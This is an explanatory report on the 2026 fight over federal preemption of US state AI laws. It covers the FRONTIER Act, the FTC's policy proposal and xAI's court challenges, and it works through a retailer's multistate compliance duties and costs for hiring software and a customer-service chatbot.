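Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with a federal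 requirement that large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Members of both parties criticized the bar on state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum AI safety standards into a maximum. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state legislators feared losing their powers. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

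On July 23 the sponsors introduced something close to that, the FRONTIER Act. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reports. The June draft and the bill would treat existing state laws quite differently.

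| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety acts in California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by federal duties | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Whistleblower rules in the California and Illinois acts | Replaced by federal protections | Probably kept |
| California's training data summaries (AB 2013) | Displaced | Probably kept |
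| California's hidden labels (SB 942) | Partly displaced | Probably kept |
| Colorado's act on automated decisions | Deployers' duties kept; developers' duties open to dispute | Kept |
| Protections for children using chatbots | Mostly kept | Kept |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore change almost nothing for the furniture retailer. It would affect the handful of companies that the state frontier laws cover, and in several respects it would require more of them than the states do. A developer would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. A laboratory with $200 million in yearly revenue, too small for the full state duties, would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.

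A licensed outside organization would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization could identify a weak framework even if the company follows it exactly, which Illinois's audits cannot do. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

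The word "new" in the preemption clause is ambiguous, since California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier acts as the clause's targets, but a court might give more weight to the statute's wording.

The more serious problem is that the bill shields more companies from state rules than it regulates. The federal duties apply only to developers above the computing threshold, which officials could raise but not lower, but the ban on state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a developer learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, it would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and no state could impose one.

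A separate provision, which Section 9 does not mention, would override state law by making licensed verification organizations immune from state lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

The House referred the bill to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal duty of care would be stricter than any requirement left in the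 frontier safety acts it would replace.

On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would answer Carson's objection, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require developers to publish security tests that the federal act lets them redact. Publishing the tests would tell the public more but might also help thieves.

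### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal of July 2026

The December order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, preempts state laws that make companies alter truthful AI output. On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under its theory, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reported.

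The proposal named a law that Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Its legal theory was doubtful even when applied to the old act. A bank that adjusts a scoring system because it wrongly rejects older applicants is not deceiving anybody, so it can obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception. The theory applies even less well to the new act, which mainly requires businesses to explain their decisions. EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. A final statement would still show companies which arguments the government might support, but judges would not have to accept them.

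### The court cases

#### Colorado

xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 act. It argued that the act was too vague, regulated conduct outside the state and violated free speech by forcing the company to change its model's output. The Justice Department joined the case with an equal protection claim. It objected that the act prohibited discrimination by AI but made an exception for uses meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

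Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on these claims. The replacement dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the main target of both suits. xAI could still challenge the rest of the law, for example by arguing that the required explanations compel speech, but that argument is harder to make about a notice to one rejected applicant.

It is unclear whether enforcement of the new act is suspended. The court's April order, issued before the 2024 act was replaced, bars the attorney general from enforcing until he has finished the rules and the court has ruled. If the order applies to the new act, he has met the first condition but not the second, because no ruling had been reported by late November. If the order lapsed with the 2024 act, he can enforce from January 1. In either case, the order does not postpone the new act itself, so businesses should be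 ready to give notices and explanations on that date.

#### California

xAI's suit over Assembly Bill 2013 concerns the summaries of training data that developers must publish. The company argues that the act takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. A federal district judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the act while the case proceeds, and xAI took the dispute to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The act remains in force.

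The free-speech claim could affect more laws. Courts usually allow states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product, and a judge had already dismissed retailers' similar challenge to New York's notice on algorithmic prices. A high-level list of data sources looks like that kind of disclosure. If the Ninth Circuit disagreed, companies could use its reasoning against other California disclosure laws, including the one that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The ruling would not bind federal courts in Colorado or New York.

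#### Minnesota

Minnesota bans "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. xAI has challenged the ban, and the Justice Department has made a filing in the case. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, but Minnesota's ban also applies to the company that supplies the tool. The ban protects children as well as adults, but it still conflicts with the White House framework, which opposes penalizing developers for other people's unlawful acts.

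The state can argue that a tool built to digitally undress people without their consent has almost no legitimate use. That argument is strong for an app that does nothing else but weaker for a general image generator that can produce such pictures among millions of harmless ones, because a broad ban might also restrict lawful images. As of November 29, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the Justice Department's task force would win a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

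### The case for one national rule

#### AI development crosses state lines

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate. Developers train a model once and offer it everywhere, so California's rules can affect a model that people use in Ohio. States reply that the same is true of cars and food. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though almost all the pork sold there came from other states. Congress has the power to regulate AI development, but its failure to do so does not take that power away from the states.

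The argument applies more strongly to training AI models than to using them. A company cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, but a landlord in Denver can easily follow Colorado's rules on rejecting tenants. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly this distinction.

#### Fifty sets of rules create uncertainty

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. H.R. 5388, an earlier House bill (text on congress.wiki), also sought to end "state-by-state regulatory uncertainty" while Congress works on national rules. States can answer that most AI bills fail and that the three frontier safety laws are nearly identical. State laws differ more in other areas, such as automated decisions, where Colorado and California will begin applying different tests on the same day in January. The FRONTIER Act would leave both tests in place, so it would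 remove inconsistencies in the area where state laws already differ least.

#### Small businesses bear the burden

H.R. 5388 also aims to spare small businesses from disproportionate burdens. That concern is fair for Colorado's act, which has no small-business exemption, but it is a poor reason to preempt the frontier safety laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Congress could also exempt small firms from particular duties without preempting the rest of a state's law.

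#### State laws could cost the country its lead over China

Trump argues that letting states complicate the rules is too risky when the industry is spending trillions of dollars and competing with China. A state law that stopped a laboratory from training a model could have national consequences, but none of the three frontier safety laws does that. Brennen points out that the federal government has itself restricted or delayed the release of leading models on national security grounds. Releases can therefore slow down even without state laws.

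#### Congress will provide the protection instead

Whether any preemption is fair depends on this last assumption. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objects that oversight would pass to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to enact meaningful AI protections. This objection was decisive against the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules, but it is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which contains demanding ones.

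The FRONTIER Act also borrows much from the states. Its computing threshold and definition of catastrophe closely follow California's law, and it requires yearly compliance audits like those in Illinois. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had much less state experience to draw on. This is a good argument for letting states keep adding protections after Congress acts, as Trahan's floor would allow.

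### Whether federal pressure changed state laws

Brennen, of New York University, suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states from acting. By July 2026, states had passed only 10 percent fewer AI laws than a year earlier, but the number of states that had passed one was down by a quarter. The four states without a regular session account for some of that drop.

If the threat to broadband money had worked, the states with the most to lose should have been the least likely to legislate. The averages weakly fit that pattern: states without a 2026 AI law had an average of $920.9 million in BEAD funding, compared with $742.2 million for states that had passed one. Moving California into the second group, where it now belongs, narrows the gap to $873.7 million against $779.6 million. (Brennen's article assigns these last two figures to the wrong groups, as a check of the arithmetic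 shows.) The remaining gap is poor evidence that the threat deterred states, because large states get more broadband money and differ from small ones in many other ways. Also, only part of each state's allocation was at risk.

The subjects of the laws changed more clearly. States focused more on child safety and data centers, both of which the order had exempted, and broad protections against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have reassured legislators but acknowledges that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Families were suing over chatbots, and residents were worried about their electricity bills. The number of data center laws also barely changed, though their content did.

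Colorado is a plausible case of federal influence, since it abandoned its discrimination law weeks after the Justice Department went to court. But the state had been trying to weaken that law since 2024, long before the order. Utah offers more direct evidence because the White House opposed a specific bill, which then failed. However, a bill on companion chatbots, an exempted subject, also failed in the same session, so Utah AI bills could fail for reasons other than White House opposition.

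Federal pressure probably stopped or softened a few bills, especially in Republican states, without reducing legislators' interest in AI legislation. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will take control on January 3, 2027. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) argues that this blocks the Republican route to preemption for the next two years. A moratorium with no federal protections now has almost no chance. The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trahan is already rewriting the preemption clause in the states' favor.

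Democrats cannot impose a federal standard alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto whatever passes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) put the party's possible totals at 56 senators and 261 representatives while votes were still being counted. Even with those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

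Hashim nevertheless predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first few months of 2027. He expects the defeat to make Republicans more willing to defy Trump and AI companies to soften their opposition. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto will instead push Congress towards light regulation. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim is more cautious about reading the vote that way, since AI does not seem to have decided most votes.

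A deal is possible because AI companies want a single set of rules for frontier models and Democrats want stricter duties than any state has enacted. But if the talks fail, the state laws stay in force, an outcome many Democrats prefer to a weak federal act. Expecting a law to pass within a few months therefore seems optimistic.

After the elections, the executive branch's task force can keep suing and the FTC can still finish its statement, although Democratic committees will be able to demand documents and question officials about both. The elections also do not change the constitutional law that judges will apply in xAI's cases.

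## What complying in several states takes and costs

Congress has not overridden the state laws, so a company that operates in several states has to work out which ones apply to it and follow each of those. Suppose the furniture retailer has stores, staff and customers in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York (including New York City) and Utah. It earns $400 million a year, enough to bring it under California's privacy rules. It buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview the highest scorers. Its website has a chatbot that answers questions about sofas and deliveries, and teenagers can use it.

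### Which laws apply

The scoring program brings in laws from every state on the list except Utah.

| Place | Law | Trigger | What the retailer must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144 | The score outweighs every other criterion | Get a yearly outside bias audit, publish a summary, notify candidates | July 2023 |
| California | Civil rights regulations | Any automated system used in hiring | Avoid discrimination; keep records for four years | October 1, 2025 |
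| Illinois | House Bill 3773 | Any use of AI in hiring | Notify applicants; avoid discriminatory effects | January 1, 2026 |
| California | Privacy agency's rules | The score decides without human involvement | Give a detailed notice and access to information; offer an opt-out or appeal unless an exception applies | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189 | The score materially influences the decision | Post a notice; explain rejections within 30 days; offer correction and human review | January 1, 2027 |
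| Connecticut | Senate Bill 5 | The score is a substantial factor | Notify each applicant in writing before deciding | October 1, 2027 |

Whether California's privacy rules belong on this list depends on how the recruiters use the scores. The rules do not apply if recruiters read every application alongside its score and have the authority to override it. If nobody opens an application that scored below 60, the rules probably apply, because the software alone has rejected those people.

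The retailer should also check whether the act covers any of its software that is simpler than the scoring program. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that Colorado's definition does not require a system to infer anything. A program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify. An online form that rejects anyone who cannot work on Saturdays may therefore come under the act, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as AI.

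The chatbot brings in fewer duties, as long as it sticks to furniture.

| Place | Law | Trigger | What the retailer must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2024 act, as amended | A customer clearly asks whether it is AI | Answer truthfully, or label the bot throughout | May 2024 |
| California | Assembly Bill 1609 | A large business uses a bot for customer service | Disclose the bot; try to provide a human within 15 minutes of a request | January 1, 2027, unless the act sets a later date |
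| Colorado | House Bill 26-1263 | The bot goes beyond a narrow topic | Estimate ages, protect minors, adopt a self-harm protocol, report yearly | January 1, 2027 |
| California | Senate Bills 243 and 1119 | The bot does more than customer service and can sustain a relationship | Follow the companion chatbot rules | 2026 and July 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut | Senate Bill 5 | The same, or the retailer markets it as a companion | Follow the companion chatbot rules | January 1, 2027 |
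| New York | 2025 companion law | The bot simulates a relationship | Give regular notices and crisis referrals | November 5, 2025 |

Connecticut's act excludes a retailer's customer service bot only if the retailer uses it solely for business purposes of the kind the act lists and does not market it to consumers as a companion, according to the General Assembly's text. A slogan such as "your friend in home design" could put the exclusion at risk.

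Colorado's act on automated decisions could also cover the chatbot if it told customers whether they qualified for a store card. The act excludes a conversational system only if it is not configured or intended for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them (Colorado General Assembly). The retailer can meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its policy.

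A bot that came to be used as a general companion would be much more expensive to keep compliant. In California it would need child-safety assessments, outside audits and time limits. It would also have to let parents turn off access for children under 16, as Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports.

### Practices that satisfy several laws

One applicant notice can serve Illinois, New York City, Colorado and Connecticut. The retailer could start with Connecticut's detailed list of contents, then add Colorado's instructions for getting more information and New York City's description of the qualifications the program assesses. It should put the notice in the application form, because Connecticut requires written notice to each applicant. It should also post it on its careers page ten business days before first using the program. New York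 City accepts a website notice, so the retailer doesn't have to hold each application for two weeks.

One bias test is also useful in several places. The results of New York City's audit could serve as evidence in Connecticut and reveal a gap before an Illinois applicant sues over it. Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) notes that employers there have an incentive to test their tools or buy ones the developer has tested. The city's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the retailer should extend the test to age and disability.

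Keeping records for four years satisfies both California's civil rights regulations and Colorado's three-year requirement. A permanent "AI assistant" label on the chatbot meets Utah's disclosure duty and probably California's.

These measures cost about the same for one state as for six, so the retailer might as well adopt the strictest version everywhere. But the cost of Colorado's explanations and human reviews rises with every rejected applicant. If 20,000 people apply in the six states and 2,000 of them are in Colorado, extending Colorado's rights to everyone would multiply that work by about ten. The retailer will probably offer those rights only in Colorado.

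#### Where the laws conflict

The retailer in this example can obey each state's law without breaking another's. The conflicts that business groups describe are mostly differences in deadlines and scope. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that Colorado's August draft gave businesses ten business days to answer a request for information about a decision, while California allows 45 calendar days. The retailer can comply with both by answering within ten business days, though this costs more.

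Business groups also told Colorado's attorney general in October that his rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The act addresses conflicts with federal law by excusing any disclosure that federal law prohibits.

A more awkward provision in the August draft would have required businesses, where possible, to suspend a rejection while they corrected data or reviewed the decision. If a rejected applicant for the retailer's only store manager opening asks for a review, the retailer could leave the job empty for up to 45 days or fill it and make the review nearly pointless. The Chamber asked for an exception for time-sensitive decisions, which seems sensible for a single vacancy but less necessary for a warehouse that hires every week.

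### Dividing responsibility with the vendor

Colorado requires the vendor's documents to include the information reasonably necessary to explain rejections, and the vendor must tell the retailer if it withholds any of it. But the duty applies only if the vendor marketed, sold or configured the program for such decisions. If the retailer bought a program for ranking sales leads and used it on job applicants, it would have to explain its rejections without the vendor's help.

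In Connecticut, the retailer can transfer its notice duties to the vendor by contract. But it remains responsible for discrimination, even if a third party provides the AI system (Djuric, 2026, *Connecticut*). Illinois and New York City put their notice duties on the employer.

None of these laws gives the retailer a right to audit its vendor, so the retailer has to negotiate one. It should at least secure the right to test the program on its own applicants, since the vendor's tests on other companies' applicants may miss a problem in the retailer's stores.

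The contract also needs deadlines. A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for the program's version number and the sources of the personal data it used. A vendor's promise to answer questions within 30 days is little help if the retailer must reply in ten business days. The statute limits the retailer's duty to information it receives from the vendor. However, according to Crenshaw, the October draft presumed that a business knows the sources its vendor used, including those further up the chain. Unless the final rules dropped that presumption, the retailer should require the vendor to name its sources before the retailer signs.

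#### Fault and indemnity in Colorado

In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. Software vendors often ask for one in their standard contracts, and Colorado now limits what these clauses can cover.

Suppose applicants over fifty win $1 million in a Colorado discrimination suit against the retailer and the vendor. The vendor knew that its program marked down people who had graduated long ago, and the retailer ignored complaints about it. If the court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the vendor, the vendor's share is $600,000 and the retailer's is $400,000.

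A clause requiring the retailer to reimburse the vendor's $600,000 would be void because it would shift the cost of the vendor's own discrimination. The act voids "the provision" and has no language preserving the rest of it. A broad clause that also covered legitimate matters might therefore be entirely void, so a careful lawyer would put discrimination claims in a separate clause.

It is less clear whether the act voids caps on damages. Many software contracts limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees, which might be $60,000. If the retailer had paid the applicants the full $1 million and tried to recover the vendor's $600,000 share, the cap would leave it $540,000 short. The retailer could argue that the cap is void because the act covers clauses that have "the effect of" holding a company harmless, but the vendor would reply that the act doesn't mention caps.

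The rule covers only liability under Colorado's discrimination laws, so the vendor can still promise to cover losses from late or missing documents. The same indemnity clause might be void for a Colorado claim but enforceable for an identical claim in Illinois. The retailer could avoid this inconsistency by asking for Colorado's rule in all six states.

Marmor and colleagues say companies must review their vendor contracts immediately because of the change. That is good advice for existing contracts as well as new ones, because the act applies to decisions made from January 1 and has no exception for contracts signed earlier.

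### Whether there are 50 frameworks

Epstein Becker Green told businesses in July that their AI programs had to account for "50 different regulatory frameworks". The retailer operates in six states, but that number is a poor measure of its compliance work. California alone has three sets of rules that could apply to its two products, not counting the companion chatbot laws, while Utah has one short duty.

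If the retailer opened stores in every state, it would find AI laws on hiring or chatbots in roughly 16 of them. CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*, written for human resources executives, criticizes an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork of employment laws but names only six states. Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026) lists 12 states with companion chatbot laws. Four states are on both lists, and Utah and Maine also have rules on telling consumers that they are dealing with AI. The lists may miss a few states, but the total is unlikely to reach 50.

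Every state has laws against discrimination and deceptive business practices, and those apply to AI too. Counting them would bring the number to 50, but the retailer had to obey them before it bought any software. The firm's claim makes more sense as advice to watch 50 legislatures, which takes time even if most pass nothing relevant. The firm offers a free tracker for this.

State AI laws overlap a great deal, though a company with users in a dozen states could still face a dozen sets of obligations, as Engine, which speaks for startups, claims. Colorado and Connecticut both define the hiring software they cover as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate" an output, and both list predictions, rankings and scores as examples. Their lists of excluded software are also similar, and both include calculators and spell-checkers. Davis Polk found that Connecticut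 had borrowed extensively from other states and that its definition of a companion chatbot largely mirrors those in California and New York.

Shared definitions save a company from analyzing the same product from scratch in each state. They save less work if the laws' triggers differ, as they do for hiring software in Colorado and California. A model bill also helps only if legislators keep its main terms, and the states that copied California's chatbot law have already changed its exceptions and added duties.

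In its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to go further and presume that a business complies with Colorado's act if it follows California's rules. That would make much of the act ineffective. California's rules do not apply when a recruiter properly considers the score, so the retailer could follow them by doing nothing and then claim to comply in Colorado. The Chamber's request for a consolidated notice is much easier to accept, since applicants would lose little.

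Tennessee is Engine's best example of a state out of line with the others. By Engine's account, Senate Bill 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets people sue for $150,000. A startup could not deal with this by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, because it would have to stop building chatbots. Engine overstated the reach of Connecticut's act on frontier developers, so a startup should read the Tennessee statute before relying on this description. The law doesn't affect the retailer, which doesn't train models or operate in Tennessee.

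### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have measured what a business like the retailer spends to comply with these laws. Crenshaw complained in October that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of the costs to businesses. The state's fiscal note estimates only the government's own costs. The Chamber represents more than three million businesses and could survey them, but it gave no cost figure in its July or September comments. Engine and CCIA also warn of higher costs without estimating them. All three groups represent companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

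California's privacy agency forecast the cost of its rules because the state requires an economic analysis of major regulations. In 2024 it estimated that the rules would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of notices and appeals for hiring software, because it also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the agency narrowed the rules before adopting them. It also relied on assumptions about how many businesses the rules would cover and how long the work would take.

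The retailer's costs in Colorado would depend partly on how many rejected applicants ask for a human review. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 people apply there and 100 get jobs, the retailer owes up to 1,900 explanations. Software can fill in most of each explanation, so the human reviews may cost more. If 5 percent of rejected applicants ask for a review, and each takes half an hour at $50 an hour, the 95 reviews cost about $2,400. If half of them ask, the reviews cost almost $24,000. Legal advice, staff training and negotiations with the vendor could easily cost more than the reviews.

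A retailer with three stores would need much of the same legal advice but would spread the expense over far fewer hires. This supports the Chamber's argument that small businesses bear a disproportionate burden. The Chamber adds that they may abandon AI tools or leave the Colorado market. Some may well give up the tools, since a shop that hires five people a year can read the applications itself, but a furniture store seems very unlikely to leave the state to avoid sending explanation letters.

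Engine worries more about lawsuits than paperwork for startups that sell AI. It argues that a private right of action, such as the one in Oregon's chatbot law, invites bad-faith claims against small companies. A startup might settle even a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. However, if the attorney general doesn't have the staff to take a case, the right to sue may be the only practical remedy for a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot.

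The benefits are no easier to estimate. If the program misreads a date and shows a ten-year gap in an applicant's career, the explanation Colorado requires may let her find the error, and the retailer may gain a good employee. A bias test might also show that the program predicts nothing useful, and the retailer could then stop paying for it. EPIC and its allies want stronger rules in Colorado because they think weak ones would deprive people of such protections. Weighing these benefits against the costs would require knowing how often the programs make mistakes that matter. Requests for correction under Colorado's act should provide some of the first evidence.

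### How many businesses are ready

There is no good public figure for how many companies have listed their AI systems and checked the list against state law. In a survey the IAPP published in 2025, 77 percent of organizations said they were working on AI governance. That work could range from drafting a policy to testing every tool, and the privacy professionals who answer such surveys probably work for unusually well-prepared employers.

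A useful inventory describes each tool as well as naming it. Law and the Workplace advises employers in Connecticut to find out what data each tool processes, what it produces and how people use the results in making decisions. How people use the results is the hardest for the retailer to find out, because a recruiter in Denver may follow the scores closely while one in Chicago ignores them, and the purchasing department's invoices would not show the difference.

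Indirect evidence suggests that many companies started late. In July, Epstein Becker Green was still urging businesses without an inventory to make one a priority. In late October, technology, banking and other business groups were still objecting to Colorado's tight timetable. Companies that were ready would have had little need for more time, though even they would probably have welcomed a later deadline.
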